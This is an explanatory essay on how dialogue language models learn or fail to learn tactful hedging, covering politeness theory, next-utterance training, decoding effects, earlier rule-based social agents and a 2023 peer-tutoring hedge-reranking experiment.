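# Coherent replies and saving face: the conflict between next-utterance training and social goals in dialogue language models

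## Face, hedges and what next-utterance training rewards

A dialogue language model writes the next turn of a conversation from the turns before it. The basic way to train one is to take recorded human dialogue and make the reply that a person gave more probable. People's replies convey content, but they also help maintain the relationship between the speakers. Researchers on dialogue systems have asked whether this training teaches a model to do both, and what to add where it doesn't.

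Suppose a pupil has tried twice to solve $2x + 6 = 14$ and has gone quiet. The tutor, who knows the next step, could say "Subtract six from both sides" or "I think you could subtract six from both sides." The mathematics is the same, but the first version gives an order and hints that the pupil should have seen the step already. The second presents the step as the tutor's opinion and leaves the choice to the pupil. Real teenage tutors talk like this. In *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?*, Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023) show one giving an algebra hint with "I think", and with "could" where "should" would have worked. They use the term "goal mismatch" for errors in which a model seems to put coherent content ahead of the social goal.

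### Face and threats to it

The blunt version puts the pupil's face at risk. English borrowed the idea of losing face from Chinese, and the sociologist Erving Goffman gave it a technical sense in a 1955 essay. Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, which reprints the essay, defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the way he conducts himself in an encounter. In other words, face is the public self-image that a person claims in an interaction and wants others to respect. A pupil who starts an algebra exercise claims to be more or less able to do algebra. The claim needs other people's cooperation, which is why Goffman describes face as "only on loan to him from society". People lose face when something comes out that does not fit the image. They can also give face to others by helping them come off better than they otherwise would, as the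 tutor does in a small way by saying "could".

Goffman calls the expected level of care for other people's face considerateness, and thinks it is strong enough for others to exploit. He notes that street sellers put on a performance that will collapse unless the reluctant customer buys, and some customers buy to spare the seller the scene. But he also writes that "maintenance of face is a condition of interaction, not its objective." Facework, meaning whatever speakers do to protect their own or another's face, is like obeying traffic rules on the way to a destination. A tutor who protects a pupil's face so well that the pupil never finds out which step was wrong has failed to teach the pupil.

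Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, built a theory of wording on this idea. Positive face is the wish to be approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without being imposed on. A face-threatening act is an utterance that by its nature endangers either one. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. A request threatens the hearer's negative face, because anyone who has understood a request is under some obligation to respond. Speakers also put their own face at risk, since someone who apologizes loses some positive face and someone who gives thanks acknowledges a debt. Compliments count as impositions too because, as Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024) explain in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, the speaker presumes to be one of the people from whom the hearer would like a compliment. The algebra tutor's instruction threatens the pupil's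 negative face by directing the pupil, and the pupil's positive face by implying a failing.

The threat to face comes from what the speaker is trying to do, and the wording only adjusts its force. Soubki and colleagues give two questions from discussions between Wikipedia editors. One editor asks why a category is named differently from the others. Another asks why somebody requested a second review three days after the first one failed. Both questions impose on the hearer in the same way, by calling for an answer, but the second reads as a challenge. Counting the soft words in a reply is therefore at best a rough guide to how well it treats the listener.

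Brown and Levinson's speaker has several options. The University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), a summary of the theory, sets them out as a decision tree. The speaker can drop the act altogether, and the tutor says nothing. The speaker can go off record, with something ambiguous enough to deny afterwards ("Hm, that six..."). Or the speaker can go on record and add some redress, aimed at positive face ("You're nearly there, let's get rid of that six") or at negative face ("I think you could subtract six"). What remains is to say it baldly. The choice depends on how heavy the threat is, which Brown and Levinson write as a sum:

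$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

Here $W_x$ is the weight of act $x$, $D(S,H)$ is the social distance between speaker $S$ and hearer $H$, $P(H,S)$ is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how large an imposition their culture considers the act to be. The heavier the act, the further a speaker moves from plain speech towards silence. These quantities have no units, so the formula is better read as a list of what matters than as something to calculate. It still predicts, for instance, that people with power over their listeners should soften less. Soubki and colleagues found a mild version of this among Wikipedia administrators, who can block other users and delete pages. An automatic politeness scorer rated the administrators' posts as polite 5% less often than other editors' posts, though it did not rate them as impolite more often.

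Critics reasonably dispute the theory's claim to hold in every culture. Japanese honorifics, for example, appear even in sentences that threaten nobody's face. It is harder to dispute that the need for politeness depends on the relationship. The same instruction can need softening for a stranger but not for a close friend, and a transcript may not show which of the two the listener is.

### Hedges, rapport and coherence

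The tutor's softening words are hedges. Wilamová (2005), in *On the Function of Hedging Devices in Negatively Polite Discourse*, describes hedges as markers that weaken an utterance, and connects them with acts such as refusing, disagreeing and criticising. Approximators make the content itself less exact, as in "You are kind of wrong." Shields leave the content unchanged but present it as the opinion of the speaker, as in "I think that you are wrong", or of a third party, as in "The doctor wants you to stop smoking." Apologizers put an apology first, as in "I'm sorry but you have to do your homework." The difference between approximators and shields matters in a subject with right answers. If an answer is simply wrong, a tutor who says "I think that's wrong" still tells the pupil so, while one who says "That's kind of wrong" tells the pupil something slightly false.

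Hedges are hard to identify. Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2022), in *You might think about slightly revising the title*, contrast "I think that you have to add x to both sides" with "I think that you are an idiot", where the same opening words soften very little. Some hedges protect the speaker instead of the listener, as when a pupil says "I think I might have to add 6" in case the answer is wrong. Others are out of place, such as "I kind of think it's raining today" said to someone who can see the rain.

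They are also fairly rare, even in conversations with many occasions for them. Raphalen and colleagues studied recordings of American teenagers tutoring each other in algebra. Of 23,156 labelled clauses, 1,964 (about 8.5%) contained a hedge, and only 128 of those were apologizers.

Whether tutors hedge depends partly on rapport, the sense of harmony between two speakers, which observers of these sessions rated from 1 to 7. In earlier work on the same teenagers, Madaio and colleagues (2017) found that tutors with low rapport gave more hedged instructions if they were confident in their tutoring. Pupils in those pairs solved more problems when their tutors hedged, while hedging made no detectable difference between pupils and tutors who were close. These are correlations in natural talk, so we can't tell whether hedging caused the better work, but they fit Brown and Levinson's expectation that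 threats to face are more serious between people who are less close.

Coherence is how well the content of an utterance follows from the dialogue so far. After the pupil's two failed attempts, "Subtract six from both sides", the hedged version and "Subtract six, obviously" are all coherent. A system that judged replies by coherence alone would have no basis for ranking one above the others.

### What the loss contains

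Training needs a number to push down, called the loss. For a model that learns to predict replies it is the average negative log-probability of the words a person really used:

$$J(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid h,\, y_{<t})$$

The history $h$ is the dialogue so far. The human's reply is a sequence of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers, and $p_\theta(y_t \mid h, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the human's next token, given the history and the reply so far. The logarithm of a probability is near 0 when the probability is near 1, and is a large negative number when the probability is tiny. The minus sign turns this into a positive loss, and dividing by $T$ averages it over the reply. If the tutor's reply began with "I"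 and the model had given "I" a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token would be 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1, it would be 2.30.

This formula has no term for the listener's face. It weights every token of the reply equally, so a model that misses "could" incurs the same loss as one that misses "so" at the same probability, whatever effect either omission has on the pupil. Vinyals and Le (2015), who built one of the first systems to learn replies this way, acknowledged in *A Neural Conversational Model* that the loss does not capture what people want to achieve when they talk. They thought it missed the longer-term exchange of information, and did not mention embarrassment. They also found that their model conversed rather well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function".

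Abulimiti and colleagues describe the basic function of a dialogue language model as producing the most coherent next utterance. This is a reasonable summary of how these models tend to behave, but it describes their training only loosely. The training loss only compares the model's probabilities with a human reply, and has no term for coherence or tact. Models pick up coherence because human replies are mostly coherent. They can pick up tact the same way, because human replies are often tactful. When a tutor in the data says "I think you could", a model that gave those words a higher probability has a lower loss.

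In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) argue that to predict what somebody will say next, a model must implicitly work out the speaker's intent, beliefs and social context. They tested training methods on a model with about three billion parameters, using a collection of everyday conversations. Ordinary training on the human replies raised the average log-probability of unseen human replies from −3.56 to −1.72. Two annotators then compared model replies with the real human ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. They chose the model's reply 36.5% of the time before this training and 47.25% after it, where 50% would be parity. The comparison covered only 100 samples, but it suggests that as the model got better at prediction, its social competence also improved somewhat.

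Next-utterance training teaches a model some social sense, but not always enough. In one test conversation, a mother is talking to a sick child. The human reply was that she had better take the child to the doctor. The trained model wrote "Maybe you should go to the doctor", which Gandhi and colleagues call "superficially coherent", since a mother would not send a sick child off alone. The reply contains a hedge, "maybe", but it softens something that should not have been a suggestion. Gandhi and colleagues then let the model write out some reasoning before each reply, and rewarded reasoning that made the real human reply more probable. The log-probability rose again, to −1.24, and in the same conversation the new model had the mother call the doctor and promise to stay at home. The training target was still the human's words, with no added term for the child's feelings.

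### Hedging in 30% of cases

A made-up case shows how a model can learn tact from this loss and still not display it. Suppose that in a large set of contexts tutors hedged 30% of the time, and that all these contexts look alike to the model. The tutors may have had good reasons for hedging when they did, such as a flushed face or a quarrel the week before, but the transcript leaves those reasons out. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to hedging. If we treat the manner of the reply as a single choice, its average cost is

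$$L(p) = -0.3\log p - 0.7\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.3/p + 0.7/(1-p)$, which is zero at $p = 0.3$. So the model with the lowest loss gives hedging a probability of 30%, for a loss of 0.611. A model that gave hedging 5% would have a loss of 0.935. The loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so this kind of training strongly discourages a model from ruling hedges out.

In general, minimising the loss brings a model's probabilities into line with the frequencies in the training data, a standard result set out in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026). *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a measure of coverage, because a model scores well only if it gives some probability to as much as possible of what people say, including in rarer manners. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that models fresh from this training often have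 well-matched probabilities, but that later training, such as training on human preferences, can make the match worse.

A decoding procedure then has to choose a reply from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable option at each step, which in the example is always the blunt manner, by 70 to 30. A model that has correctly learned that tutors hedge in 30% of these contexts therefore produces no hedges. Sampling draws options in proportion to their probability, so it would reproduce the 30%. Most systems that sample also have a temperature setting, and values below 1 make the most probable option even more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of 0.5 the hedges in the example fall to about 16%, and at 0.2 to little more than 1%.

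Researchers in machine translation have measured the same effect with pronouns. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) decoded one German-to-English model in two ways. With sampling, the model produced "she" in 35% of the cases where the correct translation had it. With beam search, which tracks several partial sentences and favours the most probable complete one, the figure was 4%, and the model often used a male pronoun instead. *To Diverge or Not to Diverge* (2024) found a different bias in beam search, whose translations were less varied than sampled ones and kept closer to the sentence structure of the original. The bias towards the original's structure was strongest where translations in the training data kept that structure about half the time. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) found a related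 problem in early chatbots, which kept falling back on safe replies such as "I don't know", and attributed it to the training loss. The arithmetic above suggests that decoding is also partly responsible.

How much of this applies to current systems is less clear. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational systems have largely abandoned beam search, so losing every hedge is an extreme that low temperatures only approach. But real decoding works token by token, which can make the problem worse than in the example. Suppose tutors hedged 60% of the time, using four wordings with different first words at 15% each, and the blunt 40% all began with "Subtract". Greedy decoding would begin with "Subtract", even though most tutors had hedged.

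Sampling corrects how often the model hedges but places the hedges at random. In the original example, the tutors hedged in 30 of 100 contexts. A model that samples also hedges in about 30, but only about 9 of those are contexts where the tutor hedged. The other 21 hedges go to pupils whose tutors spoke plainly, and 21 pupils whose tutors did hedge get an unhedged reply. The sampled replies therefore match the tutors' manner in 58 of the 100 contexts. A model that never hedges matches it in 70, so a simple agreement score would rank the tactless model higher.

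Suppose instead that the transcript shows which pupils have just failed twice, that these pupils make up half the contexts, and that tutors hedged with 55% of them and 5% of the rest. The overall rate is still 30%. A model that learns the difference can reduce its average loss from 0.611 to 0.443, so training rewards using information about how the pupil is doing. Greedy decoding would now hedge with every pupil who had failed twice, or in 50 contexts out of 100, compared with the tutors' 30. Next-utterance training can therefore produce a mismatch between coherent content and saving face, but it does not have to. The outcome depends on how much of the tutors' reason for hedging the model can recover from the history, and on how decoding treats the less common manner.

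## Dialogue systems up to 2022: tracked relationships, then learned replies

Before researchers trained dialogue models on transcripts, they coded the reasons for tact by hand. Their programs stored a few numbers describing the relationship between the speakers and used rules to choose a way of speaking based on those numbers.

### Politeness by formula

Walker, Cahn and Whittaker (1997), in *Improvising Linguistic Style*, implemented Brown and Levinson's sum for characters in interactive stories. A designer gives each pair of characters a social distance and a power value, both between 0 and 50. A table gives the imposition of each speech act, where accepting a request is 5, informing somebody of something is 15, and asking somebody to do something is 45. The program adds the three numbers. A total of up to 50 produces a direct sentence, 51 to 80 produces wording aimed at positive face,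 81 to 120 produces wording aimed at negative face, and anything higher produces a hint.

Walker and colleagues' main example is the scene in *Casablanca* where Victor Laszlo orders two cointreaux. If the waiter is an old friend with no power over him (distance 4, power 0), the total is 49 and Laszlo says "Bring us two cointreaux." If distance and power are both 40, the total is 125 and he says "You wouldn't want to bring us two cointreaux, would you?", which Walker and colleagues remark makes him sound like a wimp. A total of 125 strictly calls for a hint, but hints were hard to program, and the system sometimes used the next strategy down.

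The system also softened statements by putting "I believe" or "I feel" in front, or by adding "sort of" to the verb. This rule was crude. It turned "I reserved a table" into "I believe I reserved a table", which made Laszlo sound unsure whether he had. The imposition table was just as crude. As Walker and colleagues point out, it gave asking for the salt and asking for five dollars the same number. Distance and power stayed fixed for the whole dialogue, so two characters could not grow closer as they talked. Walker and colleagues hoped to add that feedback later.

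### An estate agent that planned its small talk

*Negotiated Collusion* (Cassell and Bickmore, 2003) describes Rea, an agent whose relationship values changed during the conversation. Rea was a life-size animated estate agent on a projection screen who interviewed people about the home they wanted. Estate agents have to ask strangers about money, and human ones often make small talk first. Rea's planner was designed to do the same.

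It stored three numbers between 0 and 1. Depth of familiarity measured how private the conversation had become, breadth measured how many topics it had covered, and solidarity stood for the sense of being alike. Each topic also had a minimum and a maximum invasiveness, low for the weather and high for personal finance. After each move the program recalculated depth:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{highest minimum invasiveness among topics raised so far}}{\text{highest maximum invasiveness among all topics}}$$

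Breadth was the share of Rea's topics that had already come up. Solidarity should have reflected shared values and beliefs, but the program had no access to those, so it estimated solidarity by dividing the number of moves Rea had made by the number Rea could make.

The planner then estimated how much each possible next move $m$ would threaten the user's face:

$$F(m) = g_1\max(d(m) - \text{depth},\,0) + g_2\,s(m) + g_3\,(1 - c(m))$$

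The first term is positive when the move's minimum invasiveness $d(m)$ exceeds the depth reached so far. The second, $s(m)$, is a fixed penalty for telling a story, asking a question or making a statement, and it disappears once solidarity passes a threshold. In the third, $c(m)$ is 1 if the move shares a topic with the current conversation and 0 otherwise. The designer chose the weights $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$.

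The third term represents the threat to face from incoherence. In Cassell and Bickmore's example, someone tells an office mate a dramatic story about the subway, and the office mate responds by asking if they want coffee. Staying on topic was part of the social goal in Rea's calculation, whereas the idea of goal mismatch sets coherence against the social goal.

Small talk reduced the amount by which a later question overshot the depth of the conversation. As an invented example, suppose the minimum invasiveness is 0.1 for the weather, 0.3 for life in the lab and 0.6 for the user's budget, and the highest maximum is 1. After a remark about the weather, depth is 0.1, so a question about the budget overshoots it by 0.5. After some talk about the lab, depth is 0.3 and the overshoot falls to 0.3.

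The program treated every possible move as a node in a network and passed "activation energy" between the nodes. A move gained energy if it served an important task goal that Rea had not yet met, or if it was about something any visitor would share, such as the room they were standing in. It lost energy in proportion to its face threat. A move that was still too intrusive also sent energy to moves that would deepen familiarity, so an unanswered question about money made small talk more likely. The program chose the move with the most energy if it passed a threshold and made logical sense at that point. If no move qualified, the program lowered the threshold and tried again. In one sample dialogue, Rea opened with small talk, asked some housing questions, went back to small talk, and only then asked what the user could afford.

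These numbers recorded only what Rea had done, without measuring the user's reaction. Solidarity went up with every move, and after many of the small-talk turns the program needed the user to answer but ignored what they said. A bored user therefore ended up as "close" to Rea as one who was enjoying the chat.

Cassell and Bickmore tested the idea with 31 people, mostly students. Some met a Rea that made small talk, and the others met one that kept to business. A hidden human operator ran both versions from scripts that matched the planner's output, so the experiment tested the conversation design and not the speech recognition. Small talk made Rea seem more knowledgeable overall. It raised extroverts' trust but made essentially no difference to introverts' trust, and it had no significant effect on how much people would pay for a flat. The small-talk version was also longer (48 turns against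 36), so the extra time with Rea may explain some of the difference.

### Rapport as something two people have

Rea's planner kept a single model of the relationship, in which closeness only increased. Zhao, Papangelis and Cassell (2014), in *Towards a Dyadic Computational Model of Rapport Management for Human-Virtual Agent Interaction*, proposed storing each speaker's state and each speaker's impression of the other's state, and updating both after every turn. They divided rapport into managing face, paying attention to each other, and coordinating. An utterance could raise or lower any of these, depending on the replies. If one pupil says "I suck at negative numbers", face and coordination both improve when the other answers "it's okay so do I" and both get worse when the other jeers.

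The model's most useful idea about tact is that the right manner changes as people get to know each other. Strangers follow general norms of politeness, but friends learn what to expect from each other and can break those norms on purpose, which can bring them closer. In the tutoring recordings that Zhao and colleagues used, one friend tells another "silly goose that's a backwards two", which increases rapport according to the model. The model also predicts that sudden politeness towards a friend will be awkward, so a system that always softened its corrections would correct friends in the wrong manner.

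Zhao and colleagues illustrated the model with excerpts from human conversations and had not yet built an agent around it. Papangelis, Zhao and Cassell (2014) outlined the software for one in *Towards a Computational Architecture of Dyadic Rapport Management for Virtual Agents*. SARA, a virtual assistant, was a complete system based on the idea. Romero, Zhao and Cassell (2017) describe its "social reasoner" in *Cognitive-Inspired Conversational-Strategy Reasoner for Socially-Aware Agents*. One module estimated rapport from behaviour such as smiling and gaze, and another classified what the user was doing socially. The reasoner used both results to choose among seven strategies, which included praise, self-disclosure and breaking a social norm, but not hedging. A greeting could be "Hi, I am Steve. May I ask your name?" or, once rapport was high, "Hey buddy!"

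Romero and colleagues report that the social reasoner raised rapport by more than 35%. The data came from 228 sessions at World Economic Forum meetings in 2016 and 2017, in which a human operator picked the assistant's lines. Rapport averaged 5.65 out of 7 on turns that used one of the strategies and 3.17 on turns that used none. The reported figure seems to be this 2.48-point gap divided by seven, which is 35.4%. But the operator chose when to use the strategies, and may have used them mostly when the conversation was already going well. Romero and colleagues evaluated the reasoner itself by replaying the recorded sessions they had used to tune its rules. That is a sensible check that the software works, but weak evidence that it would build rapport with new people.

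### Hedging between teenage tutors

The better evidence on hedges from this period came from studying people. In *I think you just got mixed up*, Madaio, Cassell and Ogan (2017) studied 12 pairs of US pupils aged 12 to 15 who taught each other to solve linear equations. Six pairs were friends and six were strangers. Each pair met for an hour a week for five weeks, and each partner tutored for 20 minutes per session.

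Madaio and colleagues measured closeness in two ways. The first was whether the pupils were friends or strangers. For the second, they cut the video into 30-second clips, and three people who knew nothing about the study rated the rapport in each clip, in random order. The researchers then calculated how likely rapport was to rise from one clip to the next, giving larger rises more weight. A "low rapport" session in their results is therefore one in which rapport was unlikely to rise, not necessarily one with low ratings. The two measures did not correlate, and some friends had low rapport while some strangers had high rapport.

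Trained annotators marked apologies, phrases like "I think", vague endings like "or something", and qualifiers such as "just" and "actually" as hedges. Qualifiers were the most common. Under this broad definition, "You just add 5 to both sides" is a hedge, although "just" might suggest to a stuck pupil that the step is easy. Tutors also filled in a questionnaire about their confidence in their tutoring, and Madaio and colleagues split them into two groups at the median score.

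Confident tutors with low rapport hedged about 3% of their instructions, and those with high rapport about 1%. Less confident tutors with low rapport also hedged about 1%, though their difference from the confident tutors was only marginally significant ($p = 0.07$). If hedges mainly signalled doubt, the less confident tutors should have hedged more. Madaio and colleagues suggest that confident tutors could risk sounding uncertain for their partner's sake.

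A separate analysis found that, among strangers, pupils attempted and solved more problems when their tutors hedged more of their instructions. That analysis did not include the tutor's confidence, and the effect appeared for strangers, not for pairs with low rapport. Madaio and colleagues found that confident tutors with low rapport hedged more, but in a partly different group, so the two results together do not show that this hedging helped those tutors' pupils. The link with problems solved was also only just significant ($p = 0.048$). Hedged instructions did not predict how much pupils improved between the tests before and after the course. Hedged comments on the pupil's understanding did predict improvement among strangers, but this result was also borderline significant.

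In pairs with low rapport, pupils were about three times as likely to explain their own steps after a hedged instruction as after a direct one. Hedging may help by giving the pupil more room to think aloud.

All of these results are correlations, because nobody told the tutors when to hedge. Tutors may find it easier to be gentle with pupils who are already doing well, so the pupils' success could be causing the hedges. Tutors answered the confidence questionnaire after the study, so good sessions could also have raised their confidence. Only six pairs were strangers, a limit that Madaio and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not measure how threatening each utterance was, so the idea that hedges worked by protecting face remains an interpretation. Testing it would require assigning hedged and direct instructions at random.

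Even so, researchers building virtual tutors had some reason to let closeness influence what the tutor did. In *Socially-Conditioned Task Reasoning*, Zhao, Madaio and colleagues (2018) later designed a tutoring agent that took rapport into account when choosing its next teaching move.

### What learned replies left out

An end-to-end dialogue model replaces this machinery with a single network that has no hand-built record of the relationship. The base model in Niu and Bansal (2018), *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, is typical of the time. It was trained on about 245,000 three-turn exchanges from film scripts and learned to produce the third turn from the first two. Those two turns were its only information about the characters' relationship, such as whether they were newlyweds or a prisoner and a guard.

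The older systems stored the relationship explicitly, so a designer could see it and change it. If Rea was too pushy, Cassell and Bickmore could increase the weight on face threat. A learned model has no such setting. It may well represent something about the relationship internally, since that helps to predict replies, but designers can't look up the value, and nothing makes the model act on it.

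But the old systems were also very limited. Rea led the whole conversation and could use each of its moves only once. It could not handle topics that users raised, and it sometimes interrupted users who tried to raise one. The learned models could answer almost anything, though not always well, and researchers now wanted to make them polite without losing that range.

### Adding politeness afterwards

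Niu and Bansal first trained a classifier to tell polite requests from rude ones, using messages from Wikipedia editors and from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. When trained on Wikipedia alone, it correctly classified 85.0% of new Wikipedia requests and 70.2% of Stack Exchange requests. They then used a classifier trained on both sources to influence replies to film dialogue in three ways.

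The simplest was to mix the dialogue model's word probabilities half and half with those of a second model, trained only on polite lines. Another was to put a politeness label in front of the dialogue history, scaled by the score of the reply that followed, so that a designer could later ask for any level from rude to polite. The third used the classifier's score as a reward. The training loss became

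$$L = L_{\text{ML}} + \beta L_{\text{RL}}, \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -(R - 0.5)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t},\, x)$$

$L_{\text{ML}}$ is the usual next-utterance loss. For the second part, the model generates its own reply $y^s$ to the history $x$, and the classifier estimates the probability $R$ that this reply is polite. If $R$ is 0.9, the bracket is 0.4 and training makes the reply more likely. If $R$ is 0.2, the bracket is −0.3 and training makes it less likely. Niu and Bansal set $\beta$, the weight on politeness, to 2.

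People then rated replies to 300 film exchanges from 1 to 5, both for politeness and for quality as dialogue:

| System | Politeness | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| Mixed with polite model | 3.23 | 3.05 |
| Politeness label | 3.63 | 3.39 |
| Politeness reward | 3.50 | 3.54 |
| Polite lines retrieved from the training data | 3.57 | 3.15 |
| Ten stock polite phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 |

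The label and the reward both made replies clearly more polite without a significant loss of quality. This was a good result for 2018, and it showed that greater politeness need not make replies less relevant. But replies that say very little can also score high on politeness. The system with the highest politeness score could only choose from ten phrases, such as "thanks." and "no problem." Niu and Bansal ran into the same problem in training. When they rewarded a reply only for being politer than the model's own default reply, the model drifted towards a few generic, very polite responses, so they went back to the fixed baseline of 0.5.

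A more serious limitation is that the classifier scored only the text of the reply, without the conversation, so it could not tell whether the reply corrected a stranger or teased a friend. Niu and Bansal recognised that some questions hardly allow for politeness. For example, nobody answers a request for their name with "My humble name is XX if you would allow me to say so." They relied on the next-utterance part of the loss to keep replies natural. But the reward always rose with politeness, even where, according to Zhao and colleagues, more politeness would make a friend uncomfortable.

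Walker and colleagues' 1997 program used a formula to calculate how polite a character should be, then put that into words with only a few stiff templates. The label model had learned many ways of being polite or rude, but someone outside the model had to choose the level.

In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu and colleagues (2021) brought back an explicit choice of strategy at each turn by placing a strategy label before each utterance. A model trained on such data can produce the label first and then a matching reply, much as SARA did. Designers can also read the label, which restores a little of the transparency of earlier systems. But if the model learns to predict labels the same way it predicts words, greedy decoding will pass over the less common strategies, as in the hedging example.

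In *Enhancing Self-Disclosure in Neural Dialog Models by Candidate Re-ranking*, Soni and colleagues (2021) had a model generate several replies and then reranked them for self-disclosure. The 2023 tutoring experiment later applied the same method to hedges. Reranking is easy to add because it doesn't change the dialogue model, but it works only if one of the candidates is suitable and the criterion fits the relationship. Rea's planner treated a personal topic as a threat if it came too early, whereas a reranker that simply prefers more disclosure doesn't take timing into account.

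## The 2023 tutoring experiment that identified goal mismatch

Abulimiti and colleagues wanted to build a virtual tutor that could soften its instructions the way teenage tutors do. They first tested whether a language model would learn to hedge just by training on the teenagers' conversations, and then whether reranking would help. They attributed most of the remaining errors to goal mismatch.

### From recordings to training data

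The experiment used the same recordings as Madaio and colleagues' work on hedging and rapport. They contain about 60 hours of algebra tutoring between 24 American teenagers, 12 boys and 12 girls, in same-gender pairs. These are real conversations, so the speakers stumble ("so just yeah just um") and correct themselves ("oh wait, actually the x would go here"). Most earlier dialogue models had learned from written or acted conversations, such as the film scripts that Niu and Bansal used.

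When Raphalen and colleagues checked the existing hedge labels, they found that annotators had marked almost every clause containing "just" or "would" as a hedge. Two people reviewed those clauses and removed the label from some, including "I would kill you!" The definition stayed broad, though, and still covers "It's actually eight" and "So then I would divide by two."

A tutor's turn can contain several clauses, so Abulimiti and colleagues labelled a turn as hedged if at least one of its clauses contained a hedge. Of the 6,562 turns, 936 (14%) were hedged. Under this rule, a long explanation with a single "actually" gets the same label as one in which the tutor softens every step.

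Abulimiti and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for testing and another 20% for validation, which means checking progress during training. On the raw test data, a model that never hedged would have matched the tutors about six times out of seven. To avoid this, they kept the 235 hedged test turns and randomly picked 235 plain ones to go with them. They left the rest of the data unbalanced, with more than six plain turns for every hedged one, to see what a model learns from hedges at their natural frequency. The unbalanced data had 701 hedged and 4,455 plain turns, which probably include the validation data, since together they make up 79% of all turns.

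### Three small models

Abulimiti and colleagues chose three models that were free to download. Facebook researchers had trained BART to restore damaged text from books and Wikipedia. DialoGPT was Microsoft's conversational version of GPT-2, trained on 140 million exchanges from Reddit comment threads. BlenderBot, also from Facebook, was trained partly on conversations that people wrote to display empathy or a particular personality, so it might have been expected to do best on a social task.

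All three models were small even for 2023. Abulimiti and colleagues fine-tuned each one (trained it further) on the tutoring data with the usual next-utterance loss. Training ran for at most ten passes through the data and ended earlier if the validation loss stopped improving.

The researchers left out ChatGPT, then new, because it wasn't free. They noted that it hedged when asked to, but not unprompted when giving instructions. Newer models seem to have the opposite tendency. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that models rely too heavily on wording that minimises imposition, including hedging, even where people prefer to express warmth or interest. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025), politer tutoring replies tended to get lower ratings for teaching quality. The 2023 results are therefore evidence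 about small models trained to predict the next utterance, and may not apply to current chatbots.

### Choosing among fifty replies

Raphalen and colleagues had suggested using their hedge classifier, a program that labels text as hedged or plain, to rerank a tutor's possible replies. Abulimiti and colleagues put the idea into practice.

For each test turn, the fine-tuned model generated 50 candidate replies by beam search, and the program ranked them by log-probability. The classifier then labelled every candidate, and the program output the highest-ranked one with the required label. If no candidate had that label, the program output the highest-ranked candidate overall.

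For example, suppose a pupil is stuck on $2x + 6 = 14$ and the required label is "hedged". The model's likeliest candidate might be "What's the next step?", its second "Subtract six from both sides", and its ninth, the first hedged one, "I think you could subtract six". The program would skip the first eight and output the ninth. If none of the 50 candidates were hedged, it would output the likeliest one, "What's the next step?"

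A larger pool would have been more likely to contain a hedge but would have taken longer to generate, so Abulimiti and colleagues settled on 50. They also stopped the models from using the same pair of words twice in one reply. This prevents the common fault of getting stuck in a loop, but it also rules out some natural speech, since a real tutor may well say "I think" twice in a turn.

The required label came from the real conversation. If the human tutor had hedged at that point, the program looked for a hedge, and if the tutor had spoken plainly, it looked for a plain reply. Reranking therefore tested only whether the system could produce the right kind of reply when told whether to hedge.

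Abulimiti and colleagues assumed that another part of a finished tutoring system would supply the label. They did not have such a component, and it proved hard to build. In *When to generate hedges in peer-tutoring interactions*, Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023) tried to predict from a related set of recordings whether the tutor would hedge next, and their best model had an F1 score of only 0.28.

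F1 is a common score for this kind of task, and runs from 0 to 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's hedges that come where the tutor also hedged. Recall, $R$, is the share of the tutor's hedges that the model matched. A model needs both to be high to score well. If it hedged only once, and in the right place, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be close to zero.

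The hedge classifier was a version of BERT, a Google language model often used for labelling text. Raphalen and colleagues had tested it on single clauses of human speech with four possible labels, three for different kinds of hedge and one for no hedge. Its average F1 was 94.9 out of 100 over all four labels but 70.6 over the three kinds of hedge. The first figure is much higher because most clauses contained no hedge and were easy to label. Reranking only required the classifier to tell hedged replies from plain ones, which is easier than naming the kind of hedge. But it also had to label whole turns written by a model instead of single human clauses.

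### The scores before and after reranking

Human annotators then labelled the generated replies as hedged or plain, with the four previous turns in front of them. Two annotators practised until they agreed well enough, and one of them labelled the rest. Abulimiti and colleagues compared these labels with what the real tutors had done:

| Model | F1 after fine-tuning | F1 with reranking |
|---|---|---|
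| BlenderBot | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| DialoGPT | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| BART | 0.44 | 0.85 |

The annotators also checked for unnatural replies and reported no concerns. They did not judge whether a hedge suited the pupil or the moment, so a clumsy "sort of" scored as well as a tactful "you could" if the tutor had also hedged at that point.

Abulimiti and colleagues did not compare these scores with a simple baseline. They also didn't say whether they calculated F1 for hedged turns alone, as in the formula above, or averaged it over hedged and plain turns. That makes a difference to how good the scores in the middle column are. On a test set with equal numbers of hedged and plain turns, some strategies that ignore the conversation altogether would score as follows:

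| Strategy | F1 for hedges alone | F1 averaged over both labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedge | 0 | 0.33 |
| Hedge at random as often as in the training data (13.6%) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Hedge at random half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always hedge | 0.67 | 0.33 |

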